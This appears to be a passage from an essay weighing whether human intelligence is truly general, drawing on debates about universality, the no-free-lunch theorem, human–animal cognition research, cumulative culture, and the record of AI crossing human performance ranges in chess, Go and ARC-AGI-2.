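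The dispute between Hassabis and LeCun in December 2025 was largely about whether being able to learn something in principle is enough for general intelligence. LeCun made his remarks in The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025), a podcast episode published on 15 December. Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter's term for success at achieving goals across all computable environments. By general intelligence, Hassabis meant only the ability, in principle, to learn anything computable. He called human brains and AI foundation models, the large models behind today's chatbots, "approximate Turing Machines".

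Hassabis also accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it is learning, as The Decoder reported. This grants nearly all of LeCun's point about brains in practice. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about whether "general" should describe what a system could do under ideal conditions or what it can do under real ones.

Even on Hassabis's view, something besides universality must separate a human mind from a machine that falls well short of it. In January 2026 he said that current AI systems were "nowhere near" human-level artificial general intelligence, according to Fortune (2026). If foundation models are already approximate Turing machines, universality can't be what those systems lacked.

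Goldfeder, LeCun and two co-authors took the other side in February 2026. They think that evolution made humans very good at the skills they needed to survive, and that people mistake this for generality. How hard a task feels is therefore a poor guide to how hard it really is. Walking across a cluttered room feels easy and chess feels hard, but engineers took much longer to build machines that could walk than machines that could play chess.

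Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many consider the best chess player of all time. He shows as well as anyone how far humans can adapt to chess, yet he would lose to a program that isn't especially hard to write. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, and that he impresses us because the rest of us are so bad at it.

Defenders of universality can say that Carlsen is merely slow. Suppose a chess program examines ten million positions before each move. Carlsen could follow the same program by hand and play just as well as the computer, but at a minute per position, each move would take him 19 years. Whether this makes him bad at chess or only slow depends on whether time limits count as part of the game. They do in tournaments, and time is also limited in most of life.

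Carlsen's losses show that a general learner can end up worse at chess than a specialist machine, which both sides accept. Even when time is limited, the losses don't show that humans lack generality. Goldfeder and colleagues use a stricter standard, saying that people can't adapt to many tasks outside their evolved range "at a high level". But they don't specify how high, and if the standard is the best possible performance, no finite learner will be general.

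They reply to Hassabis that they aren't confusing universal intelligence with general intelligence, because they think humans have neither. They doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines, but say that even if brains are, limits on memory, time and attention let us handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

The sliver is certainly tiny. A rule could assign a yes or no to every possible set of answers to 50 yes-or-no questions. Most such rules have no pattern, so the only way to store one is to list its result for each of the 2⁵⁰ sets of answers, which takes about 140 terabytes. With 300 questions, the list would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. But this limit applies to every finite mind, including any superintelligence. If it means that humans aren't general, then nothing could be, and we'd need another word for what people can do that chess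 programs can't.

Goldfeder and colleagues also say that we feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots. This explains the feeling well, but we can discover a blind spot without perceiving it. Each human eye has a patch with no light receptors, where the optic nerve leaves the eye, and the brain fills in the gap so we don't notice it. In the 1660s the physicist Edme Mariotte found this patch by working out where it should be and making an object disappear from view. People have also discovered that bats navigate by echoes, which humans generally can't do well. There may be blind spots that no human method would reveal, but we can't infer how many from the ones we know about.

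### No free lunch

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to the theorem, all search methods that never check the same place twice do equally well when their performance is averaged over all possible problems.

The smallest interesting case has two boxes, A and B, each of which may or may not contain a coin. We want to find a coin by opening as few boxes as possible. One method opens A first, and the other opens B first. There are four possibilities:

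| Contents | Boxes opened, A first | Boxes opened, B first |
|---|---|---|
| Both empty | 2 | 2 |
| Coin only in A | 1 | 2 |
| Coin only in B | 2 | 1 |
| Coin in both | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Opening A first saves a step when the only coin is in A and adds one when it is in B, so the averages are the same. With more boxes, a method can use what it has found to decide where to look next, but this doesn't help on average either, because a clue is misleading in as many arrangements as it is helpful.

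The averages are equal only because all four possibilities count equally. Suppose we learn that nobody ever puts a coin in A without also putting one in B. That removes the second row. Over the three remaining cases, opening A first takes five openings in total and opening B first takes four, so a little knowledge about the world has made opening B first the better method.

Wolpert proved a similar theorem about learning in 1996. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) explains that every learner gets 50% on examples it hasn't seen, on average across all possible problems with two answers. Those problems include a world in which the sun has risen every day and rises tomorrow, and a world with the same past in which it doesn't rise tomorrow. If both count equally, we can't use past sunrises to predict whether the sun will rise tomorrow.

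Goldblum and colleagues reply that real problems are nothing like a random sample of possible ones. Their argument uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. Almost all long strings of 0s and 1s look like coin tosses, and each needs a program about as long as itself. At most about one string in a million can be shortened by 21 bits or more. The average in the theorem therefore consists almost entirely of noise, from which nobody could learn anything. Real data, such as photographs and medical records, usually compress well because they contain patterns.

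They also tested whether different subjects share enough structure for one learner to handle them. They took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, rearranged the numbers into images and gave them to neural networks designed for recognising pictures. The images showed nothing recognisable, but the networks still learned patterns that held for new examples. In other experiments, the language model GPT-3 gave higher probability to sequences that simple rules could generate, and so did similar models before training.

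This is a good reason to think that the theorem doesn't rule out general learners. A system that can represent many patterns but prefers simple ones can do well on a wide range of real problems. The experiments don't show that human brains learn this way, or that they learn everything equally well.

The theorem also can't show that humans are more specialised than an AI would be. Over all possible problems, a superintelligence, Carlsen and someone who guesses at random would do equally well on average. Legg and Hutter avoid this result by giving simple environments more weight than complex ones.

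Goldfeder and colleagues also make a more practical argument for specialisation that doesn't depend on the theorem. Resources are finite, so a system that devotes all of them to predicting the shapes of proteins should do it better than one that also has to fold laundry. This is plausible when the tasks have little in common. But learning several tasks together can help when they share structure, as Goldfeder and colleagues accept. A doctor who learns statistics, for example, may become better at medicine. Goldblum and colleagues found that even quite different tasks often share structure.

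### Can tools make up the difference?

Deutsch answers that people can make up for the limits of their brains with paper and computers. This is a strong answer to the first example, since a person with a computer doesn't have to spend 3,100 years on a token.

But having a computer do the work doesn't by itself help anyone follow it. If it printed all 98 billion results and the person read one a second, reading them would again take 3,100 years. To understand the calculation within her lifetime, she would need a much shorter account that left out nothing important.

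Sometimes people can get such an account by grouping parts together, as Ruthenis says they do with chess moves and traders. An engineer, for example, can treat an airliner's engine as something that burns fuel and produces thrust, because the engine affects the rest of the aircraft in a few ways that are easy to describe. If a greater mind's reasoning also divides into parts with few connections between them, people could understand it one part at a time. But if every part depends on all the others, people could use paper and computers to store and run the reasoning without necessarily understanding it.

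Tools also help with some limits much more than others. They barely help when the time or memory a problem needs grows exponentially, as in the suitcase example. They help more with the limit in Legg's theorem, because a person with a library and a computer full of programs is a larger predictor than the person alone, though somebody must first write the right books and programs.

The speed of whoever uses the tools also matters. An AI system can use computers too, and it doesn't have to read a screen. Suppose a machine makes a thousand decisions a second, and a person has to approve each one, which takes her a minute. She needs almost 17 hours to approve one second of the machine's work. A faster computer wouldn't help, because her own speed is the limit. She could ask another AI to approve the decisions, but then much of the judgment would be the AI's.

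### With a deadline, and without one

If thinking is computation, universality implies that people could carry out every step of a superintelligence's thinking, given unlimited time and paper. A superintelligence therefore couldn't rely on some magical ingredient that people lack.

For most purposes, though, people need an answer by a certain date. A patient with a year to live gets no benefit from a cure that takes researchers 500 years to find. With a deadline, a fast enough mind can do things that a slower one can't, and a better method can matter more than speed. The third part of the threshold claim is then false even if both minds are universal. Deutsch can fairly reply that he was never talking about deadlines, but people who fear superhuman AI usually worry about what it might do before anyone can respond.

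Universality doesn't separate people from other animals, or even from washing machines. If someone trained a chimpanzee to follow a universal machine's rules and gave it an endless supply of paper, it could carry out every calculation in quantum theory, but nobody would think it understood physics. Any threshold between chimpanzees and people has to concern what they can learn and explain for themselves.

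## Do humans differ from other animals in kind or in degree?

Charles Darwin wrote in 1871 that humans and other animals differ mentally in degree and not in kind. Most psychologists who compare species still agree with him, and in recent decades they have reported tool use, planning and rudimentary grammar in animals that earlier researchers thought incapable of them. But chimpanzees, whose ancestors split from ours about six million years ago, have not developed quantum theory. The comparison between humans and other animals is the only case in which we can look for a threshold of general intelligence that a species may have crossed.

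### Relations between relations

Darwin's most direct recent critics are Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008), in *Darwin's mistake*. They distinguish seeing that two things look alike from seeing that two relations are alike. A pigeon can learn that two red discs look the same. A preschool child can also see that a bird is to its nest as a dog is to its doghouse, although a nest looks nothing like a doghouse. Penn and colleagues think that no other animal compares relations in this way. They think the same ability underlies much of what seems special about people, including grammar and explanations that involve unseen things, such as gravity or another person's beliefs.

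Apes, baboons and pigeons have all passed some version of a matching test, which seems to refute Penn and colleagues. An animal that sees the pair AA has to choose BB over CD, and one that sees EF has to choose GH over JJ, so the right answer shares a relation with the sample but no objects. Penn and colleagues reply that an animal could pass just by choosing the picture that looks about as varied as the sample.

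Fagot and others trained two baboons and two people on pictures of 16 icons, either all alike or all different. Both species learned the task and could do it with new icons. When the researchers cut the sample to two icons, the people's performance barely changed. The baboons did as well as before when the two icons were the same, but no better than chance when they were different.

Entropy, a standard measure of variety, explains the pattern. If all the icons are alike, the entropy is zero, however many there are. Sixteen different icons have an entropy of log₂ 16 = 4 bits, but two different icons have only log₂ 2 = 1 bit. So when there are fewer icons, the entropy of the "different" pictures is much closer to that of the "same" pictures, which stays at zero. However, two baboons are a small sample, and even if an animal can pass the test without any concept of sameness, other animals may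 pass it by using one.

Bownds (2008) reports in *Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds?* that most published replies to Penn and colleagues were hostile, and that several cited dolphins and birds that seem to reason flexibly about relations. Wasserman (2008) suggested in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* that animals might do better if they first had the experiences that prepare children for relational thought, though nobody has yet identified those experiences. Lupyan (2008) asked in *Taking symbols for granted?* whether the discontinuity between human and animal minds comes from symbols outside the head.

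In *Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008), Thomas Suddendorf replied that the gap looks wide because all our closest relatives have died out. If Neanderthals and *Homo erectus* were still alive, psychologists could test whether their abilities fill the gap or fall on one side of it.

Penn and colleagues' claim is also milder than their title suggests. They accept that evolution has no unbridgeable gaps. The discontinuity they describe is in how closely a mind approximates a system that, like a computer, handles symbols by rules. A mind could move closer to such a system in small steps.

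### A larger brain of the same design

In her chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013), the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel argues that the human brain is an ordinary primate brain made larger. Biologists used to treat it as an exception among mammals because it is about seven times as large as our body size would predict. Her team broke brains down into a liquid full of cell nuclei and counted the nuclei in samples. They found that the average human brain has 86 billion neurons, about as many as one would expect in a primate brain of its size. She estimates 28 billion for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas.

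Humans benefit from being primates, because large primate brains are packed with neurons almost as densely as small ones. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons as another is about 35 times as large, while the same increase makes a primate brain only about ten or eleven times as large. A rodent brain that weighed as much as ours would have only about 12 billion neurons.

Herculano-Houzel predicted that humans would have more neurons than any other animal, and suggested that this number alone might explain our abilities. But Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014) later found, in *The elephant brain in numbers*, that an elephant's brain had 257 billion neurons, three times the human figure. Of these, 97.5% were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The rest of the elephant's brain had only about 6 billion, whereas people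 have about a fifth of their 86 billion in the cerebral cortex alone. The comparison therefore favours humans only if neurons in the cortex matter more than those in the cerebellum, as some researchers had already proposed.

The human brain may also have grown unevenly. According to *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, makes up nearly 30% of the neocortex in humans and 17% in chimpanzees. *A Brain for Speech* describes recent evidence that the prefrontal cortex grows together with other higher-order areas across primates, so its larger share in humans needn't mean that they evolved a special organ for planning.

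Neuron counts are good evidence that humans evolved without a new kind of brain. They provide little information about how the neurons are connected. They also can't rule out a threshold, since a brain that fits the primate trend could still be the first one large enough to do something new.

### How more capacity could produce new abilities

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024), in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, think this is what happened. They use "information capacity" to mean how much information a mind can store and pass between its parts in a given time. They call theories like Penn's "silver bullets" because each treats one special ability as the cause of all the others. One of their objections is that people also do better than other animals at tasks too simple to require any such ability.

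In one such task, food is under the odd one out of three wooden objects. Monkeys took 3,508 trials to choose correctly 90% of the time and chimpanzees took 2,208, while six-year-old children took 96. People can also learn more than 2,500 pictures in five hours, whereas baboons took three to five years to learn between 3,500 and 5,000. But chimpanzees perform similarly to people on some memory tests. After a year of practice, they could recall the positions of five briefly flashed numerals about as well as people, although people were better with six.

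These comparisons are hard to interpret because six-year-olds have had years of language and teaching. Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute the children's faster learning partly to instruction. But they also describe a project that gave a child and a bonobo similar experience of language from the age of three months. Both learned to use a keyboard of symbols. Over nine months of testing, the child's utterances grew from an average of 1.91 meaningful units to 3.19, while the bonobo's stayed at 1.15. The bonobo understood far more than he produced, and could tell "put some water in the coke" from the reverse. He had trouble with long requests that joined two things with "and", which Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute to memory.

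In their explanation, a difference of degree becomes a difference in kind because a whole class of rules becomes available when memory grows from three items to four. A learner that can hold only two or three items at once might see AB or ABA, but can't see that ABAB repeats itself. An analogy such as "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" also has four parts.

They checked this by looking for computer programs shorter than the sequences they generate. For sequences of up to about four or five items, there was generally no shorter program, so even an ideal learner would have found no pattern and could only have memorised them. The exact length at which shorter programs appear must depend on which operations the programs start with, but it makes sense that very short sequences contain little to discover.

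Cantlon and Piantadosi also cite a theorem about machines with a fixed number of states, which fail to check deeply nested brackets. If a machine's memory grows more slowly than log(log *n*) as the length *n* of its input increases, it can recognise only the patterns that these machines can. More memory can therefore give a machine a new ability. But the theorem is about how memory grows with the input, and human and chimpanzee brains both have a roughly fixed size, so strictly speaking it puts us in the same class as chimpanzees.

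They argue against Penn that young children also fail tasks involving relations between relations, and that chimpanzees succeed more easily once they have learned tokens for "same" and "different". Some crows also manage relational matching. Penn and colleagues could reply that the crows are only comparing how varied the pictures are, so more matching tests of this kind may do little to settle the disagreement. The chimpanzees' improvement is more interesting because, if a plastic token makes a relation easier to think about, apes may be closer to human reasoning than their unaided performance suggests.

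The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Both think that humans can do things other animals can't, and that these abilities evolved from an ape brain. They mainly disagree about whether evolution added a new mechanism or expanded the existing ones enough to produce these abilities.

### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

If humans simply have more general intelligence than other animals, they should do better on every kind of task. Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007) with 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees from African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans from a care centre in Indonesia. The children could talk but were years away from starting school. Each participant spent three to five hours on 16 tasks. The physical tasks involved finding hidden rewards, comparing amounts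 and understanding causes, and the social ones involved following gestures, copying solutions and working out someone's intentions.

These are the average proportions of correct responses:

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causes | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **Social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
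| Learning by watching | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Others' goals and attention | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The children were no better than the chimpanzees at the physical tasks overall, and were much worse at using a stick to reach a reward (23% against 74%). But they did much better on the social tasks. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that the early human advantage is a specialised skill at learning from and communicating with other people.

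About two thirds of the social gap between children and chimpanzees comes from learning by watching, which the researchers tested with only three trials. In one, an experimenter showed how to open a plastic tube with a treat inside. The apes tried to bite it and break it open, as the Los Angeles Times' *‘Cultural intelligence’ gives toddlers advantage over chimps* reported, while the toddlers copied the experimenter. Without these three trials, the children would still lead by about 69% to 49%.

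The experimenters were human, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage. De Waal, Boesch and colleagues (2008) objected that apes do learn socially from a familiar ape or a person they have bonded with, and can pass on what they learn quite faithfully. Herrmann and colleagues had anticipated some of this objection. Earlier studies using the same social tasks had found no significant difference between human and ape partners, and the bolder apes did no better on the social tasks than the shy ones. Tomasello and Call (2008) defended such comparisons more generally, arguing that captive apes don't seem to have fewer cognitive skills than wild ones. The objection casts doubt on the 10% figure as a measure of what chimpanzees can learn from each other. It matters less for the tie in the physical tasks, which is the main evidence against a general advantage at that age.

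The children's advantage may not be limited to social tasks. Herrmann and colleagues note that the children also did better on the causal tasks that didn't involve handling a tool, such as working out from a rattle where a reward was. Perhaps children are better at understanding hidden causes, including other people's intentions, which is close to Penn's view. Cantlon and Piantadosi could say that learning by watching someone is harder, because the demonstration happens once and at someone else's pace. But if greater capacity were the children's only advantage, we would expect them to do better on the physical tasks than they did.

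### Knowledge that accumulates

A small advantage in learning from others could have large effects later. Someone who learns as a child how to make a bow can spend her adult life improving the arrows, and her children can start from her improvements. This is cumulative culture, in which each generation adds to what earlier ones discovered. Other apes also pass on some habits, but there is little sign that they build on them in this way.

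Michael Tomasello, one of Herrmann's co-authors, thinks that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would have cognitive skills not very different from those of other great apes. Discover's *The long journey to complex thought* describes his account, in which our ancestors first foraged together in small groups and pointed things out to each other, and the groups later grew. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) that human brilliance comes from sharing information across communities and generations. *Socio-cultural brain reprogramming* (Żuromski and Pacholik-Żuromska, 2024) quotes Henrich's remark that we stand on the shoulders of "a very large pyramid of hobbits".

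If this is right, the threshold may belong to populations that retain knowledge, and looking for it inside a single brain would be a mistake. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how this could work. Each generation keeps a fraction *f* of the knowledge it inherits and adds a fixed amount *d*:

*K*(next generation) = *f* × *K*(this generation) + *d*

Knowledge levels off when each generation loses as much as it adds. The loss is (1 − *f*)*K*, so this happens when *K* = *d*/(1 − *f*). Starting from nothing, the totals are:

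| Generations | *f* = 0.90 | *f* = 0.99 | *f* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1*d* | 1*d* | 1*d* |
| 10 | 6.5*d* | 9.6*d* | 10*d* |
| 100 | 10*d* | 63*d* | 100*d* |
| 1,000 | 10*d* | 100*d* | 1,000*d* |
| Limit | 10*d* | 100*d* | none |

Suppose it takes 50*d* of knowledge to build a boat that can cross the open sea. A population that keeps 90% of its knowledge each generation will never build one, while a population that keeps 99% can do it by the 69th generation, or after about 1,700 years. Someone who arrived later would see one species that builds boats and another that can't, and might look for a part of the brain that explains the difference without finding one. Making everyone in the first population twice as inventive would raise its limit only to 20*d*, still too little for a boat.

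In this model, knowledge grows without limit only if nobody forgets anything. But people who know more can usually discover more. Suppose each generation also adds 2% of what it inherits, so the old total is multiplied by *f* + 0.02 before *d* is added. If *f* is 0.97, this factor is 0.99 and knowledge levels off at 100*d*, but if *f* is 0.99, the factor is 1.01 and knowledge grows without limit, as the number of neutrons does in a chain reaction.

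Retention also depends on how many people know a skill. If each person who knows a skill has an even chance of passing it on, a skill that only one person knows has a 50% chance of dying out in each generation. If seven people know it, the chance that they all fail is less than 1%. A population could therefore cross the threshold by growing or by meeting its neighbours, with no change in anyone's brain. The model ignores the time learning takes, which could slow the growth in skills as there is more to learn.

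Archaeology offers some support. Figurines, cave paintings and specialised tools became much more common around 50,000 years ago. *Storage of Information and Its Implications for Human Development* suggests that denser populations may help to explain this, and that modern behaviour probably developed more gradually in Africa. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* reports that hunter-gatherers in Central Europe made sequences of signs that could hold roughly as much information as the earliest protocuneiform, a forerunner of Mesopotamian writing that appeared some 35,000 years later. This is only an upper limit on how much the signs conveyed, and nobody can read them. Still, these people seem to have had the mental abilities needed for writing before they had a culture that would make use of them.

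### From chimpanzees to superintelligence

One argument for superintelligence starts from the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and built in much the same way, yet humans can do things that chimpanzees never could. A similar increase beyond the human level might therefore produce a mind as far above us as we are above chimpanzees. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* makes the related point that humans look highly intelligent next to other species but may look less so on a scale that runs up to whatever is physically possible.

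Comparing chimpanzees with humans gives good evidence that a fairly modest change in a brain can have enormous effects, but much weaker evidence about what a further change would do. The two species give us two points, and a curve through them could keep rising or flatten out just above us. Extinct humans would be useful extra points, but we have their skulls and tools and no measurements of their intelligence. Herculano-Houzel estimates from skull sizes that *Homo erectus* had about 62 billion neurons and Neanderthals between 76 and 90 billion, within or close to the modern range. These estimates show that the brain grew in steps, but they don't show whether ability also did.

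The reason humans pulled ahead of other animals affects what we should expect above the human level. If Penn is right and our ancestors gained the ability to reason about relations, an AI with the same ability wouldn't gain a similar advantage over us from it. There might be another such ability that we lack, but we can't find out by comparing ourselves with chimpanzees.

Cantlon and Piantadosi's view gives more reason to expect further differences in kind. Nothing in it makes the human memory span special, and they say that some rules and patterns are too long or complex for humans to comprehend. A mind that could hold forty items at once might see patterns that we miss, just as a learner who can hold only three items misses ABAB. We struggle with sentences like "The key the man the dog bit lost was mine". But we can work out on paper that the dog bit the man and the man lost the key. Chimpanzees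 can't make up for their limits in this way, so our limits may be less of a barrier than theirs.

Because biology and culture changed together, it is also hard to say how much of the human advantage an AI could get from a better "brain" alone. Biology matters, since the bonobo with the keyboard had much of a human child's experience and still fell behind. Culture matters too, since people 40,000 years ago had brains much like ours but no cities or science. We probably can't say what share of the advantage comes from each, just as we can't say how much of a rectangle's area comes from its width.

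On the cultural account, a single clever AI working alone might achieve less than the comparison with chimpanzees suggests. But AI systems can learn from human culture, and developers can copy a trained system along with everything it has learned, whereas a child spends years learning only part of what her parents know. If many copies could also share what they discovered, they might accumulate knowledge faster than people do.

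## How wide is the human range, and how much room is there above it?

Eliezer Yudkowsky used to illustrate his talks on AI with a drawing of a scale of intelligence. A mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all stand near the left end, with the last two almost touching, and the line continues far to the right. His 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model* contrasts this with the scale people use in everyday life, which has the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other.

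The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, one of Yudkowsky's childhood heroes, saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and said that Einstein should be far off to the right. Yudkowsky was speechless. He had been picturing planet-sized computers there, though he admits that they came from science fiction, which isn't evidence.

The drawing combines two claims, that the human range, from the weakest unimpaired adult to the best person, is narrow and that there is a lot of room above it. Either could be true without the other. People could be bunched just below a ceiling, or spread widely over the lower part of a scale that extends far beyond them.

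### Narrow by what measure?

The line in the drawing has no units, so whether the human range is narrow depends on what we measure. Yudkowsky compares brain designs. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and at most a few minor genetic differences separate them.

*The range of human intelligence*, by the research group AI Impacts, compares performance instead and argues the opposite, that the human range is large relative to the space below it. In one year of the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. A 1957 study found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. All these people were already good enough to be in their field, so the full human range must be wider still.

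The psychologist David Wechsler argued in 1935 that human capacities vary surprisingly little. On measures with a true zero, he found that the best person in a thousand usually did only two or three times as well as the worst.

Both findings can be right, because small advantages multiply. Suppose a scientist's output is the product of five factors, such as how many ideas she has, how well she picks among them and how fast she writes. If she is 60% better than a colleague at each, she produces 1.6⁵ times as much, or about ten times. The two scientists are therefore much closer together on each factor than they are in output. People who worry about AI usually care about output, which makes Hofstadter's version of the scale more defensible than it first looks.

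### How long AI took to cross the range

Another way to measure the range is by how long AI took to cross it. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) gives a figure of about 49 years, from 1957 to 2006. In 1957 a program played about as well as a beginner, and in 2006 a program called Rybka reached a rating of 2902, higher than any human has ever had. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but winning one match doesn't show that a program is the stronger player overall.

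AI took about 38 years to cross the human range in draughts, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*. Arthur Samuel showed his program on television in 1956, and in 1994 the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before illness forced him to withdraw. Go took over 30 years, according to Grace (2020), *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. Programs were better than beginners by 1987, and AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player in 2017.

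AI crossed the human range much faster in recognising photographs. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) uses a test that gives the player five guesses at what a picture shows. Five untrained people got a median of 81%, and the better of two people who had studied the categories got 94.9%. The best AI system got 84.7% in 2012 and 95.5% in 2015, so AI went from the untrained level to the trained one in three years. The sample of people is tiny, and nobody knows how well a very talented person would do after years of practice.

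Some of the early dates are also uncertain. For example, the 1957 chess rating comes from a graph with no stated source. But even with an error of ten years, AI would still have taken decades to pass through the human range in each of the board games, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it does so almost instantly.

Chess programs also kept improving at about the same rate after they reached the top of the human range. Their ratings rose about 43 points a year between 1957 and 2006, while they were catching up with people, and about 47 points a year from then until 2020. We would expect this on the continuous view, though chess is only one game.

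These histories aren't quite a test of Yudkowsky's drawing. A beginner and a champion differ mostly in practice, while the drawing compares the brains of a village idiot and Einstein. Years are also an odd unit of distance, since they depend on how many people were working on the problem and how fast their computers were. If computers had improved twice as fast, chess programs would probably have crossed the human range sooner, even though the range would have been just as wide.

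We can also measure how long a single system, rather than a whole field, takes to cross the human range. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started from random moves and, by playing against itself, became far better at chess than any human within hours. It could do so because researchers had spent decades working out how to build it. For anyone worried about AI, the important question is whether a future crossing will resemble the field's decades of progress or AlphaZero's hours of training. People will have years to notice if each step needs new research, but they may not if a general system can pass through the whole range in one training run.

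### Similar brains and very different results

Yudkowsky's argument from brain design seems to show that AI should cross the human range quickly. If the brains of the slowest and sharpest people are nearly identical, whoever can build one should soon be able to build the other.

Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, rejects this with an analogy. You have a yard full of rocket cars that all look the same, but some reach hundreds of miles an hour and others barely crawl. You are building a car that is slightly slower than the slowest of them. You shouldn't expect it to go like a rocket as soon as it reaches two miles an hour. The slow rocket cars have something broken, such as the fuel tank, that an afternoon's work might fix, whereas your car is slow because you haven't yet invented the rocket car.

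In the same way, the cleverest people may be those in whom the human design works best. A brain can fail in many ways while keeping the same basic design. Grace points out that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, yet AI surpassed dead people long ago and did not then quickly surpass living ones.

This analogy has a basis in genetics. Each child is born with some new harmful mutations, and natural selection slowly removes them. If every child has *U* new ones and each lowers the number of descendants by a fraction *s*, the average person carries about *U*/*s* of them. With invented values of *U* = 2 and *s* = 1%, the average is 200, and chance alone would put most people between about 170 and 230. If many of these mutations affect the brain, people will differ in intelligence. They would differ by the same amount whether improving on the best human brain was easy or nearly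 impossible, because neither *U* nor *s* depends on that.

This is a good answer to the argument from similar brains. It also rules out the opposite argument, that AI must cross the human range slowly because people vary so much. AI Impacts accepts this, and says we can conclude very little about the pace of AI without knowing why people differ.

One of Grace's readers asked whether computers might quickly become better examples of the same design. Grace replied that it would be strange if a field with so much effort going into it had a good design but only broken examples of it. That seemed reasonable in 2015, but developers have since often made language models much more capable by training similar designs with more data and computing power. A small model looks rather like a rocket car with very little fuel, so the analogy may be less reassuring than it was.

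In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), Scott Alexander thought that mutations didn't fully explain why AI could take so long to cross the gap between an average person and Einstein, when the gap between a mouse and an average person is surely much greater. One of his answers is that people play chess with brains built for something else. He imagines a girl whose parents have locked her powerful gaming computer so that it only runs Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks, and it performs a couple of operations a second. Chess beginners may be using their brains in much the same way, which would put them close to the bottom of the scale for chess, whatever else they can do.

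Alexander's other answer is that Hofstadter was right. He uses a made-up IQ scale for all animals, on which mice score 10, chimpanzees 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. If AI took five years to reach the chimpanzee and kept improving at the same rate, it would need another 45 to reach Einstein, and would spend most of that time inside the human range. Alexander found the idea shocking but not reassuring. If evolution got from 20 to 200 in a few million years, intelligence may be easy to increase once the basic design exists, just as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to make bigger.

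### What Yudkowsky conceded

Language models made a better test because they can do a bit of almost everything. In 2025 someone wrote on X that the last few years had shown that the drawing's tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein was completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance. He later explained that he meant the time AI would take to get from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein, and he hadn't changed his mind about how much room there is above Einstein.

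He also argued in his defense that the crossing so far had taken about five years, less than 7% of AI's 75-year history. He thought AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, which OpenAI released in 2024. He also pointed out that he had won a bet with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected slower progress, on whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025.

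Five years is a small part of 75, so the drawing is fairly accurate about proportions. It is less accurate about how much warning people would get. Some people who argued with Yudkowsky at the time remember him expecting days, weeks or months. In 2017, Alexander gave the example of an AI that reaches the average person's level on 1 January 2040 and Einstein's on 2 January.

Others think the slow crossing has more to do with how language models learn. A model trained to predict text written by people quickly becomes about as capable as the people who wrote it. Getting further is harder, because the internet contains a great deal of ordinary writing and very little by geniuses. Developers then have to find other ways to improve the model, and each one takes research. On this account, a system that didn't learn from people might not slow down near the human level at all.

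This is plausible, and Yudkowsky seems to believe something like it. But it predicts a slowdown, which the measurements don't clearly show. The length of the tasks AI systems can complete kept growing at least as fast after developers began to rely less on imitating text. A related suggestion is that models make up for mediocre reasoning with a huge amount of knowledge. If so, they could match experts in many fields while still needing far more examples than a person to learn something new, and placing them at a single point in the human range would be misleading.

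On some tests, AI has also moved from below the human average to above it very quickly. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation designed it to be easy for people and hard for AI. Human testers averaged 60%. The best AI score rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 84.6% in February 2026.

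The comparison with chess isn't entirely fair. The average human score doesn't show how the best testers did, so AI may not have crossed the whole human range, and developers try hard to raise their scores on any well-known test. Still, progress on ARC-AGI-2 may have been so fast because the systems had already learned a great deal from other tasks, whereas the chess programmers of 1957 started with almost nothing. If so, AI will probably keep crossing the human range faster as systems become more general, and the old board games will be a poor guide to how long the next crossing takes.

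### Tasks with a ceiling

The amount of room above the human range also varies from task to task. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, describe two reasons it can be small. Some tasks, like noughts and crosses, are so easy that people already do them almost perfectly, and others are so hard that even a superintelligence couldn't do them well.

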